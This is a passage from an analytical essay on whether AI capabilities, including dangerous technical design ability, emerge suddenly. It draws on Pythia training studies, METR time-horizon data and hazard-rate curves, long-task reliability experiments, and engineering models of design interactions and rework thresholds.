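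The newest evidence comes from tracking single models during training. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Pythia, a family of small open models with copies saved throughout training. In one task, the model is given a sequence, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to continue it. The probability it gave to the right next token stayed very small, then jumped between one saved copy and the next. For most of training, these copies are 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. Because that probability is a continuous measure of a single token, a pass mark or compounding over a long answer can't explain the jump. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports breaks in several continuous measures at the same point in training.

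The largest Pythia model in the study has 410 million parameters, less than a four-hundredth of GPT-3's 175 billion. A jump during one training run is also different from a jump between one finished model and a larger one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all. It leaves open which of the others reflect a real change inside the model.

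### Skills that work only in combination

Baherwani and colleagues traced the jump to attention heads, the parts of a network that select which earlier tokens to use. To continue a repeated sequence, the model needs both a head that attends to the previous token and a head that copies. When the researchers replaced the attention patterns in the earlier copy of the model with those from the later copy, most of the missing ability appeared at once.

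They built an even clearer example from bits, each 0 or 1. The model sees 16 bits and has to produce 16 more, each determined by whether three particular input bits contain an odd or even number of ones. Knowing only two of those three bits gives no better odds than a coin toss, so no way of scoring the output, however continuous, could give partial credit for using just two. In training, the loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped abruptly each time the model learned the rule for one output bit.

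Several theories explain emergence as the result of combining skills. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning* lists one by Arora and Goyal from 2023. Schaeffer and colleagues describe another, by Michaud and colleagues, in which a model learns many small separate skills, or "quanta", and can do a task once it has every skill the task requires. This would explain how abilities can appear abruptly while average loss falls smoothly. If thousands of skills each arrive suddenly but at different times, their combined effect on the loss looks smooth.

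The same calculation applies to missing skills and unreliable steps, but the results mean different things. Suppose a design needs 20 skills and each model of a certain size has a 90% chance of having learned any one of them. About 12% of such models will have all 20. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time also succeeds in about 12% of attempts, so it will eventually succeed if it keeps trying. But a model that lacks a skill will fail every attempt until it learns that skill, and may then succeed routinely. Repeated testing would therefore reveal the unreliable agent's partial ability but not that of a model missing a skill.

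There is some evidence for this all-or-nothing pattern between models. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports on many small models trained on addition from different random starting points. At many model sizes, performance on sums longer than those in training fell into a high group and a low group. Depending on which runs the researchers plotted, performance on the same task could appear to rise smoothly or abruptly with model size. An average over many runs could therefore rise smoothly even if each run either has the ability or doesn't. That average is of limited use to a developer trying to predict the result of training a single very large model.

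### Is "mirage" the right word?

The word "mirage" suits the claim that something inside a model must have changed abruptly because its score did. It suits the change in usefulness much less well, because someone who needs correct sums gains a great deal when a model goes from 3% of answers right to 59%, even if the number of wrong digits fell in a straight line. Wei and colleagues left two tasks out of their partial-credit check, one of them unscrambling words, because they thought exact match was the only sensible way to score them. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best measure arguably depends on what people want from the model, and they say they don't claim emergent abilities are impossible.

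The harm from a dangerous technical design usually depends on whether the product works. If a weapon with 99 of its 100 parts right does nothing, all-or-nothing scoring tracks harm, and the share of correct parts matters only for predicting it. But all-or-nothing scoring doesn't make the threshold sharp, since an unchecked chain of steps is also all-or-nothing and has a coarse threshold.

The right measure may also depend on who is using the model. A novice can't use a design with one mistake in it, but an expert might find and correct the mistake. For the expert, a design's usefulness depends on how many mistakes are left, which is close to what token edit distance measures, so help from a model would grow more gradually. Some attacks also do harm in proportion to how far they get. A cyberattack aimed at a hundred organisations still does damage if it breaks into only ten.

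### Could anyone find the warning sign in advance?

Schaeffer and colleagues' paper claims much less than the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable", which Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) used in its account of the paper. A model's error rate per step gives a smooth leading indicator when its failures come from many small, independent slips. But if the model fails because it lacks a skill, every measure of its output may stay flat. Pre-training loss still falls smoothly in that case, but Du and colleagues only learned that a loss of 2.2 was important by training models past it.

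Some researchers have used small models to forecast the abilities of larger ones, and *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) summarises several methods. PassUntil (2024) measures success rates far too low for an ordinary test to detect and extrapolates them to larger models. Snell and colleagues give small models extra training on a task, which makes the ability appear at a smaller size, and use the shift to estimate when it would appear without the extra training. With DataDecide, a set of models trained on 25 different collections of text, continuous measures made results on five well-known tests more than 80% predictable from 0.01% of the final compute. These results count against the claim in Havlík's *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) that a network's complexity makes it practically impossible to predict when an ability will appear.

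The methods don't carry over easily to dangerous design. To calculate the probability that a model gives to the right answer, a tester has to know that answer, and for a new weapon it may not be known. There may also be many designs that would work. Measuring a very low success rate requires only a way to recognise success, but a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts needs about 10,000 attempts on average to succeed once. Running that many attempts is easy for arithmetic problems but not feasible for anything that somebody has to build. Snell and colleagues' method would require training models to do the dangerous task.

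Testers can still measure error rates on single steps and the component skills they believe the task requires. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends also looking inside the model for quantities that change before the visible jump. In Baherwani and colleagues' experiment with bits, two attention heads narrowed their focus sharply as the loss dropped, so tracking that focus would have given little warning. A forecast based on component measurements also depends on testers having listed every step and skill the task requires, because one missing skill can keep a model's score at zero however well it does on the rest.

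## How does the success of AI agents fall as tasks get longer?

Testers can measure how success depends on task length, without listing each task's steps, by giving an agent many harmless tasks of different lengths and recording which ones it completes. METR's time horizons are the best-known results of this kind. They come from more than a hundred tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

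In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR sets the length of most tasks by paying skilled professionals to attempt them and averaging the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve of success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Horizons are measured in human time, and agents usually finish several times faster than people do. The professionals also start each task without background knowledge, so an employee who already knew the code might finish a "two-hour" task in much less time.

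### The newest measurements

In early 2025, the best agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. By August, GPT-5 had reached 2 hours 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the twelve-hour figure literally, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that range covers more than a year of progress. METR had few very long tasks, often had to guess how long those would take a person, and was running out of tasks that the newest agents couldn't do. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it noted on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

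METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Agents did worse on work that requires judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. Both accounts are second-hand, so these values are rough.

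Estimates of the doubling time have become shorter. METR's original estimate, for models from 2019 to early 2025, was seven months. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January and estimated 89 days for the period since 2024, compared with 109 days on the old set. The choice of tasks changes the estimate by about a fifth, and METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Four months is a reasonable round figure for calculations, with three and seven months as alternatives.

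### Does the hazard rate fall during a task?

In 2025, Ord proposed that a constant hazard rate could explain METR's results. On that model, the 80% and 99% horizons are about a third and a seventieth of the 50% horizon. Ord calculated that if horizons double every seven months, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about a year after the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about four years after. If they double every four months, the delays shrink to about six and a half months and two years.

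The measured gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is wider than a constant hazard predicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon, but Ord considered this departure from the prediction within the margin of error. The LessWrong user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's 80% figure for GPT-5 as 25 minutes, less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. These ratios are only weak evidence because METR reads both horizons off a fitted S-shaped curve, and a different curve would give different ratios.

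Gus Hamilton then reanalysed METR's data with a curve that lets the hazard rate change during a task. On this curve, known as the Weibull distribution, the chance of completing a task of length t is

exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ),

where λ sets the overall scale and k, the shape, determines how the hazard changes. If k is 1, the hazard is constant. If k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. A curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well, so a better fit alone would prove little. What persuaded Ord was that k came out significantly below 1 for every AI model. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted that his constant-hazard hypothesis was probably wrong.

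The estimates of k cluster around 0.6 for AI agents, while the figure for people is about 0.37. With k at 0.6, the hazard ten hours into a task is about 40% of what it was after one hour. For people, it falls to about 23%. The effect on success rates is large at both ends:

| Success rate, for a 50% horizon of one hour | 5-minute task | 8-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (k = 1) | 94% | 0.4% |
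| AI agents (k = 0.6) | 86% | 9% |
| People (k = 0.37) | 76% | 22% |

An agent with the same 50% horizon as a person is therefore better than the person at short tasks and worse at long ones. Better models have mostly had a larger λ, which stretches the curve over longer tasks, but k has hardly changed, so the curve's shape has not become more human so far. The estimates for individual models are noisy. Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a k closer to the human value, because its 50% horizon was excellent but its 80% horizon was only average. Its k turned out to be about the same as other agents'.

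METR itself fits a log-logistic curve, on which the odds of failure rise by a fixed factor each time the task doubles in length. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of about 0.6, so each doubling multiplies those odds by about 1.8. That slope also implies a declining hazard, so both the log-logistic and the Weibull curves support Hamilton's main point. They fit the data almost equally well, with the log-logistic slightly ahead, but differ greatly for very short and very long tasks. Ord reports that the 99% horizon is one twentieth as long on the Weibull curve as on the log-logistic, and that the data can't settle which is right. He slightly favours the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data.

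The size of that gap depends on the fit. With the average value of 0.6 for both curves, an agent with a 12-hour 50% horizon has a 99% horizon of about four minutes on the log-logistic curve and about 40 seconds on the Weibull. A constant hazard would give ten minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, partly because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

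### Mixing easy and hard tasks

A set of tasks can show a falling hazard even if the hazard is constant during each task. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent, with a 50% horizon of eight hours, and the other half are hard, with a 50% horizon of 30 minutes. The agent completes 45% of two-hour tasks. If it faced the same constant hazard on every task, it would complete only 4% of eight-hour tasks, but it completes 25%, almost all from the easy half. The average hazard falls over time because the attempts that haven't yet failed are increasingly on easy tasks. Ord raised this possibility in his first essay.

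METR's data suggest that this mixing of easy and hard tasks is substantial. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and sometimes succeeds on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on each task and tried each one six times, it would get all successes or all failures on only about 3% of them, compared with the actual share of about two thirds. Length alone is therefore a rather poor predictor of whether GPT-5 can do a particular task, and part of an agent's apparent improvement during a task must come from differences between tasks.

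This matters for dangerous technical design because a developer usually wants to know about one task, not the average of a varied set. If mixing explains all of the decline in hazard, the hazard on each task is constant, and success at any one task rises more quickly as agents improve than METR's curve for the whole set. If agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, METR's gentler curve applies to a single task as well.

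### When every step is equally hard

Sinha and colleagues removed the mixture by building a long task from identical steps. They gave a model a dictionary that paired five-letter English words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers gave the model the plan and all the knowledge it needed, so any failure had to come from execution. They could lengthen the task by adding turns or giving several words per turn.

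The first test covered seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. The models got one word at a time and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Larger models stayed accurate for much longer than small ones, although the small ones could often do a single step just as well.

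The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model updated the total properly, even when the total it started from was wrong. They suggested that the growing record of the conversation may have made the task harder, or that the models may have been reacting to their own earlier mistakes.

To separate these, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With no mistakes in the record, the smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, so length alone lowered their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters lost almost none. But every model, including the largest, became less accurate as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers suggest that because models are trained to predict likely text, a record full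 of mistakes makes further mistakes more likely.

Thinking before answering removed the effect. Qwen3 models trained through reinforcement learning to reason at length were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. This may be because their reasoning usually didn't refer to earlier answers, or because the system deleted that reasoning after each turn. For models that didn't think first, deleting the earlier conversation helped, but telling them to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

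In a further experiment, the researchers put all the words into one turn and measured how many a model could add correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, the large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six. With it, DeepSeek-R1 managed more than 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent, GPT-5 made about one mistake per 10,000 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet about one per 1,900.

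The first experiment's rising hazard and Hamilton's falling one come from different conditions. METR's agents can reason before they act and repair their mistakes, whereas a single mistake in the running sum ends the error-free record even if the model corrects it later. METR's tasks also vary in difficulty, unlike the steps in the running sum. Sinha and colleagues found that earlier mistakes also made later ones more likely in three more realistic tests of agents, so a weak agent that doesn't reason may have a rising hazard during a single task. The running-sum result gives little reason to expect one in newer agents, which usually do reason.

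### Different kinds of work decline at different rates

The study of 23,392 runs in *Beyond pass@1* compared three kinds of work. Its 396 tasks ranged from under five minutes to over two hours of human time, with equal numbers of tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. Ten open models attempted each task three times, both with and without a notepad for storing observations. The score here is the weighted share of a task's parts that the agent completed, averaged over all ten models:

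| Kind of work | Under 5 minutes | Over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.71 |

One reason for the difference is that the time a task takes a person is a poor measure of how many actions an agent needs. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes might need four to eight actions from an agent, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. An agent that is 97% reliable per action would complete six actions without an error 83% of the time and twenty actions 54% of the time. The decline with length also depends on the model. On tasks longer than half an hour, Llama 3.3 70B succeeded at 68% of web research tasks and 12% of software engineering tasks, while Kimi K2.5 succeeded at close to 80% of both.

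*Beyond pass@1* concludes that success falls faster than independent errors would predict, because an agent that has gone wrong tends to stay wrong. As evidence, it reports that GLM-4.5 Air failed before finishing the first part of a task in 1% of runs on the shortest tasks and 25% of runs on the longest. But the longer tasks may simply be harder from the start, which would explain these early failures at least as well. The average success rate over all ten models hardly changes between the two longest groups of tasks (50.5% and 52.1%), which suggests that the risk of failing at each further step falls, rather than rises, as a task goes on.

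Some failures come late in a run. DeepSeek V3, one of the best models in the study, began using its tools in a disorganised way in 19% of runs on the longest tasks, typically after about 17 steps. Most of the weaker models almost never did this, probably because they followed simple routines that rarely completed the task. The notepad didn't improve any model's score on tasks longer than half an hour, and it lowered the scores of six. The tests also limited how much text an agent could process in one run, which may have made some of the longest tasks look harder than they were.

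OpenAI's figures for its own research staff vary just as widely. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a model's training, but at only 25% of requests to write code for running and serving models. A single time horizon for "AI agents" doesn't show differences of this size, and METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

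### From 10% to 90% in calendar time

Suppose an agent completes a task of fixed length 10% of the time on a single attempt. The time until a successor completes it 90% of the time, also on a single attempt, depends on how many times the horizon has to double and how long each doubling takes.

With a constant hazard, raising the success rate on a task from 10% to 90% requires the total hazard over the task to fall by a factor of 22, as in an unchecked chain. That takes log₂ 22 ≈ 4.4 doublings of the horizon. On the Weibull curve, it takes 1/k times as many, or 7.4 for k = 0.6, because each doubling cuts the total hazard by only about a third instead of a half. On a log-logistic curve, the odds of success have to rise from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81. That takes 6.3 doublings if each one doubles the odds (a slope of 1), and 7.3 with METR's measured slope.

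| Curve | Doublings, 10% to 90% | Months, at one doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 4.4 | 13 | 18 | 31 |
| Log-logistic, slope 1 | 6.3 | 19 | 25 | 44 |
| Log-logistic, METR's slope | 7.3 | 22 | 29 | 51 |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 7.4 | 22 | 30 | 52 |

At one doubling every four months, the transition therefore takes between one and a half and two and a half years. The log-logistic curve with METR's slope and the Weibull curve give almost the same answer. If agents acquired the human value of k, the same transition would take twelve doublings, or four years.

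The choice of curve matters much more at low success rates. Rising from 0.1% to 10% success takes about six months with a constant hazard, eleven months on the Weibull curve, and 31 months on the log-logistic curve with METR's slope. On the log-logistic curve, weak agents occasionally complete tasks far beyond their horizon, so rare successes start much earlier. METR's data are least informative about this early part of the transition.

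These times assume that the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, that the curve keeps its shape, and that the task resembles the ones METR uses. They also apply METR's curve for a varied set of tasks to a single task. If the hazard falls because the set mixes different tasks, the constant-hazard figure of 18 months is the better estimate for a single task, even though the average success rate across the set takes 30 months to rise as much. A task that depends on one missing skill could go from failure to routine success faster than any of these curves implies.

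OpenAI's figures allow a rough check on the arithmetic because they follow tasks of roughly fixed length over time. Between March and the autumn of 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. If the later figures are for October and the hazard is constant during a task, the hazard would have had to halve about every seven and a half months. On the Weibull curve, the horizon would have had to double about every four and a half months, which is close to METR's recent trend. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the agents got better, which makes the comparison much less reliable.

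The same figures also show that agents can do much worse on ordinary work than on METR's tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests, and about nine minutes at Google. He calculates that projections of METR's 80% horizon are 33 times too long for the work at OpenAI. If the two horizons grew at the same rate, this 33-fold gap would delay the whole transition by about five doublings, or 20 months, without slowing it. Naam argues that the horizon on real work is growing more slowly, in which case the transition would both start later and take longer.

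The 16-minute estimate is less surprising if the hazard falls during a task. An agent that completes 46% of three-hour tasks would have an 80% horizon of about 52 minutes if the hazard were constant, but about 22 minutes if it followed the Weibull curve.

Progress may also be speeding up. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that, by October 2026, the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considers the estimate very uncertain, giving a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also cautions that the underlying index may exaggerate the gain because it covers tasks that are easy to verify. If the doubling time fell from four months to two, every time in the four-month column would halve. A more gradual acceleration would shorten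 the times by less. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting from four months, the transition would take about 15 months with a constant hazard and 22 on the Weibull curve.

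## Do interactions between parts create a critical point in design work?

The parts of a technical design have to work together. This could matter a great deal, but a task's length in human hours doesn't capture it. An engine may meet its own specification and still be too heavy for the frame another engineer designed. One argument for expecting dangerous capability to appear suddenly is based on how fast these interactions multiply as a design grows.

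A design with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of parts, or 4,950 pairs for 100 parts. Suppose every pair has to be right, and a designer gets each one wrong independently with probability e. The design then succeeds with probability (1 − e)^(n(n − 1)/2). For a 100-part design to have a 50% chance of success, the error rate can be at most about 0.014% per pair, compared with about 0.7% per part in an unchecked chain.

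| Parts | Pairs | Error rate per part for even odds (chain) | Error rate per pair for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 6.7% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.69% | 0.014% |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 0.069% | 0.00014% |

A design with ten times as many parts therefore needs about two more nines of reliability, where a chain needs one.

This requirement is steep, but it doesn't create a sharp threshold. A design with 4,950 pairs behaves exactly like an unchecked chain of 4,950 steps, so the error rate per pair still has to fall by a factor of about 22, from 0.047% to 0.0021%, for the task success rate to rise from 10% to 90%. Interactions delay this transition but don't make it any quicker. If the designer is as likely to get a pair wrong as a part, the delay is between five and six halvings of the error rate.

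When every pair of parts has to be right, success falls more abruptly as the design grows than it does in a chain. Doubling the number of parts roughly quadruples the number of pairs, so a designer with a 50% chance of success on 100 parts has only a 6% chance on 200, compared with 25% in a chain. The same designer succeeds 90% of the time with 39 parts and 10% of the time with 182. These sizes differ by a factor of 4.7, the square root of 22, compared with the full 22 for a chain. If every group of three parts had to be right, the factor would be 2.8. In the most extreme case, every possible group of parts interacts in its own way, and each added part doubles the number of groups. Four or five extra parts would then take the designer from 90% success to 10%. Even then, for a design of fixed size, the error rate would have to rise by a factor of about 22 to cause the same drop.

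The growth in interactions also makes a sudden jump in the size of workable designs less likely. Halving the error rate lets a designer attempt only 1.4 times as many parts with the same odds of success, compared with twice as many in a chain. If the error rate halves every four months, going from 100 parts to 1,000 takes more than two years (6.6 halvings), compared with just over one year in a chain (3.3 halvings). Smaller designs would also start to succeed well before large ones. When the 100-part design works once in a thousand attempts, a 50-part version works 18% of the time, compared with 3% in a chain.

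The argument also assumes that mistakes about different pairs are independent, which is doubtful. A designer who misunderstands one part may get many of its 99 interactions wrong. If every mistake about an interaction came from a misunderstood part, only 100 independent mistakes would be possible, and the design would be an ordinary chain again.

### Real designs have far fewer interactions

The premise that every pair matters is weaker still. Engineers often record dependences in a *design structure matrix*, a table with a row and a column for each part or task and a mark wherever one depends on another. If most pairs interacted, these tables would be nearly full. For large designs they are nearly empty, as the counts in Braha (2018), *Complex Design Networks*, show:

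| Design | Parts or tasks | Recorded links | Possible pairs | Links per part or task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 120 | 417 | 7,140 | 3.5 |
| Operating software | 466 | 1,245 | 108,345 | 2.7 |
| Pharmaceutical plant | 582 | 4,123 | 169,071 | 7.1 |
| 16-storey hospital | 889 | 8,178 | 394,716 | 9.2 |
| Linux kernel | 5,420 | 11,460 | 14.7 million | 2.1 |
| Logic chip | 23,843 | 33,661 | 284 million | 1.4 |

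In the top four rows, the parts are tasks in a development project and the links are flows of information between them. In the Linux row, they are subroutines and the calls between them, and in the chip row, they are logic gates and the signals between them. The designers of the hospital project would need an error rate of 0.0085% per link to have a 50% chance of getting every recorded link right without checking. If every pair of tasks interacted, the required rate would be 0.00018%, about 48 times lower.

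The largest designs in the table have the fewest links per part, which suggests that interactions can grow roughly in proportion to n. But a chip and a hospital are too different for the comparison to show how interactions increase as one kind of design grows. Between the vehicle and the hospital, the number of links rises roughly as n to the power 1.5. If that held generally, the transition would span a factor of about eight in size, compared with 4.7 if every pair of parts interacts and 22 if the parts form a chain.

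Engineers limit interactions by dividing a design into modules. If they split 100 parts into ten modules of ten, each module has 45 internal pairs and the ten modules form another 45 pairs, for a total of 495 instead of 4,950. With 1,000 parts and one more layer of modules, the total is 4,995, so the count grows almost exactly in proportion to the number of parts. The social scientist Herbert Simon called such systems "nearly decomposable", meaning that interactions are strong within subsystems and weak between them.

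Small, closely fitted designs can be much denser. *Performance Variability and Project Dynamics* (Huberman and Wilkinson, 2004) reproduces a matrix of dependences for the appearance of a car's interior, covering ten components such as the seats, carpet and instrument panel. Of the 90 possible dependences of one component on another, 52 are above zero, though many are very weak. A dangerous design that resembles one tightly packed module would fit the interaction-count argument better than one that resembles an operating system.

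These records also leave out interactions that nobody has noticed. Braha blames the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 on mixed units of measurement, and two pieces of software that use different units can each be correct on its own. To finish a design, designers have to judge correctly that the pairs without a recorded link don't affect each other, and the number of those pairs grows with n². Most are easy to rule out (the carpet will not interfere with the horn), so the effective number of interactions is probably much closer to the number of recorded links than to the number of possible pairs.

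A change can spread far through a design even when most tasks are linked to only a few others. *The Statistical Mechanics of Complex Product Development* (Braha and Bar-Yam, 2007) found that tasks form tight clusters in the four development projects in the table. In the software project, two tasks that share a neighbour are about 15 times as likely to be linked as they would be in a random network of the same size. Tasks in that project are still only 3.7 links apart on average, so a change to one task may reach almost any other through a few intermediate changes.

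### When a fix causes new faults

Counting interactions treats each one as right or wrong for good. In practice, engineers find faults and fix them, and a fix to one part can upset others that depend on it. Let R be the average number of new faults that each fix creates. If a design starts with F faults, fixing them creates FR more, fixing those creates FR², and so on. As long as R is below 1, the average number of fixes is

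F + FR + FR² + … = F/(1 − R).

A design with 100 initial faults needs 200 fixes on average if R is 0.5 and 1,000 if R is 0.9. At R = 1 the average becomes infinite, which is a critical point like the one in the lump of uranium.

Interactions affect R through the number of links each part has. If a part has k links and a fix to it upsets each linked part with probability c, then R = kc. With the hospital's nine or so links per task, R reaches 1 when a fix upsets any given linked task 11% of the time. With the vehicle's 3.5 links, R reaches 1 at 29%, and in a 100-part design where every part interacts with every other, it reaches 1 at about 1%.

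The chance of finishing a design changes sharply with reliability around this point. Suppose a team starts with 100 faults, can make at most 1,000 fixes, and introduces new faults independently at random. It finishes within that limit about 10% of the time when R is 0.945 and about 90% of the time when R is 0.865. If R is proportional to the error rate, the transition width is about 1.09. With a hundred times as many initial faults and allowed fixes, it is about 1.01. An agent could therefore go from rarely finishing a large design to usually finishing it by cutting its error rate by a tenth or less.

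The threshold is sharp only if the design starts with many faults. At R = 1.1, a design with a single fault settles 82% of the time, because the run of new faults dies out by chance. With ten initial faults the chance of settling is 14%, and with 100 it is about four in a billion.

It also depends on rework coming from errors. If an engineer correctly decides to fit a heavier engine, somebody has to strengthen the frame, and greater reliability won't remove that work. Suppose such unavoidable changes contribute 0.8 to R and errors contribute the rest. In the project with 100 initial faults, the contribution from errors would have to fall from 0.145 to 0.065, a width of about 2.2. If unavoidable changes alone took R above 1, even a perfectly reliable agent would fail unless it changed the structure of the design.

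Variation between attempts also widens the transition. An agent may start one attempt with a good overall plan and another with a poor one, so each fix does more damage in the second. If R varied between attempts by about 10% around its average, the width would be about 1.3, and it would not shrink much further as the design grew. That is still much narrower than the factor of 22 for an unchecked chain.

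Sparse designs weaken the argument from counting interactions, but they make the argument from rework more worrying. If the number of links per part stays the same as a design grows, so does R. An agent with R slightly above 1 would fail at every large design, but a small improvement that brought R below 1 would let it finish designs of any size, given enough time. Counting interactions seemed to rule out such a sudden jump in the size of design an agent could handle.

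But a design can settle and still be wrong. Faults that no check reveals add nothing to R, because they never lead to a fix. However low R is, the faults that remain at the end compound as they do in an unchecked chain. Crossing the critical point therefore lets a large design settle, but undetected faults can still make it fail.

### Many tasks with unequal links

A single value of R treats all parts alike. Smith and Eppinger's *work transformation matrix*, which Huberman and Wilkinson build on, allows every pair of tasks to have its own strength of interaction. The project's state is a list of how much work remains on each task. An entry of 0.2 in the row for task i and the column for task j means that each unit of work on j creates 0.2 units of rework on i. Multiplying the list by the matrix gives the work remaining after the next round:

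x(t + 1) = A x(t).

After a few rounds, the work remaining on every task usually shrinks or grows by the same factor each round. This factor is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, λ, which plays the role of R. The project converges if λ is below 1 and diverges if λ is above 1.

Huberman and Wilkinson give the example of an invented software project with three modules: a user interface, a database and a network layer. They add entries to the matrix for how fast each task progresses without the others. On its own, each module would have between 60% and 70% of its work left after a week. Because work on each module creates rework on the others, they have between 84% and 97% left instead. The matrix's largest eigenvalue is about 0.91. If the weekly pattern stayed the same, the team would need about 34 weeks to get every module below 5% of its original work, compared with nine weeks if the modules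 were independent. If the interactions between modules were about a third stronger, the project would never finish.

The matrix also shows how a critical size can arise. If n tasks interact at random, λ is roughly n times the average entry. Huberman and Wilkinson checked this by generating 1,000 random matrices for each size from 3 to 15 tasks, with an average entry of 0.15. With that average, λ passes 1 at about seven tasks. If the tasks form a hierarchy of clusters, λ grows only like the logarithm of n, according to a result they take from earlier work on ecosystem stability. If λ were exactly 0.15 × ln n, it would not reach 1 until the project had nearly 800 tasks.

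Halving the strength of interactions would double the critical size of the unstructured project to about 13 tasks. In the clustered project it would square the critical size, from nearly 800 to about 600,000. These sizes are not literal estimates, because the logarithm describes only how fast λ grows and the true constants are unknown. Still, modest gains could matter far more in a well-organised project than in a disorganised one.

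Braha and Bar-Yam reached a similar threshold with a different model, in which every task is either resolved or unresolved. At each step, a resolved task may become unresolved again, and the chance of this rises with the number of unresolved tasks that feed information into it. An unresolved task becomes resolved with probability r, the *completion rate*, provided that its unresolved neighbours don't disturb it. Let β stand for how sensitive a task is to each unresolved neighbour, and k for the average number of incoming links. For a random network, their equations show that the project resolves every task if

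βk < r.

If βk is larger than r, some share of the tasks stays unresolved indefinitely. This condition doesn't depend on the number of tasks, so large and small random networks with the same k have the same threshold.

They tested the equations by simulating a random network of 100,000 tasks with about 12 incoming links each and a completion rate of 0.75. At a sensitivity of 0.061, the project resolved every task. At 0.064, about 9% of the tasks were still unresolved when the simulation settled. If success means resolving every task, a 5% rise in sensitivity therefore turned certain success into permanent failure. The share of unresolved tasks changes more gradually, rising from zero at the threshold. Someone who measured only that share might think a project just above the threshold was nearly finished, even though its team was creating faults as fast as it removed them.

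The pattern of links can move the threshold a long way. In the real software project, tasks that receive information from many others also tend to send it to many others, so they pick up problems easily and then spread them. If the project had the same average number of links but they were random, it would stop converging at a critical sensitivity of about 0.237. Correcting for these busy tasks lowers the prediction to 0.086, and the simulation on the real network gave 0.103, less than half the value for random links.

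In the vehicle, pharmaceutical and hospital projects, by contrast, the tasks that receive the most information are mostly not the ones that send the most. In the General Motors vehicle project, only two tasks are in the top ten for both, one of them "track total vehicle issues". This separation helps those projects converge, because few tasks both pick up problems easily and spread them widely. In all four projects, fewer tasks have many incoming links than have many outgoing ones. Braha and Bar-Yam suggest this is because people can handle only so much incoming information.

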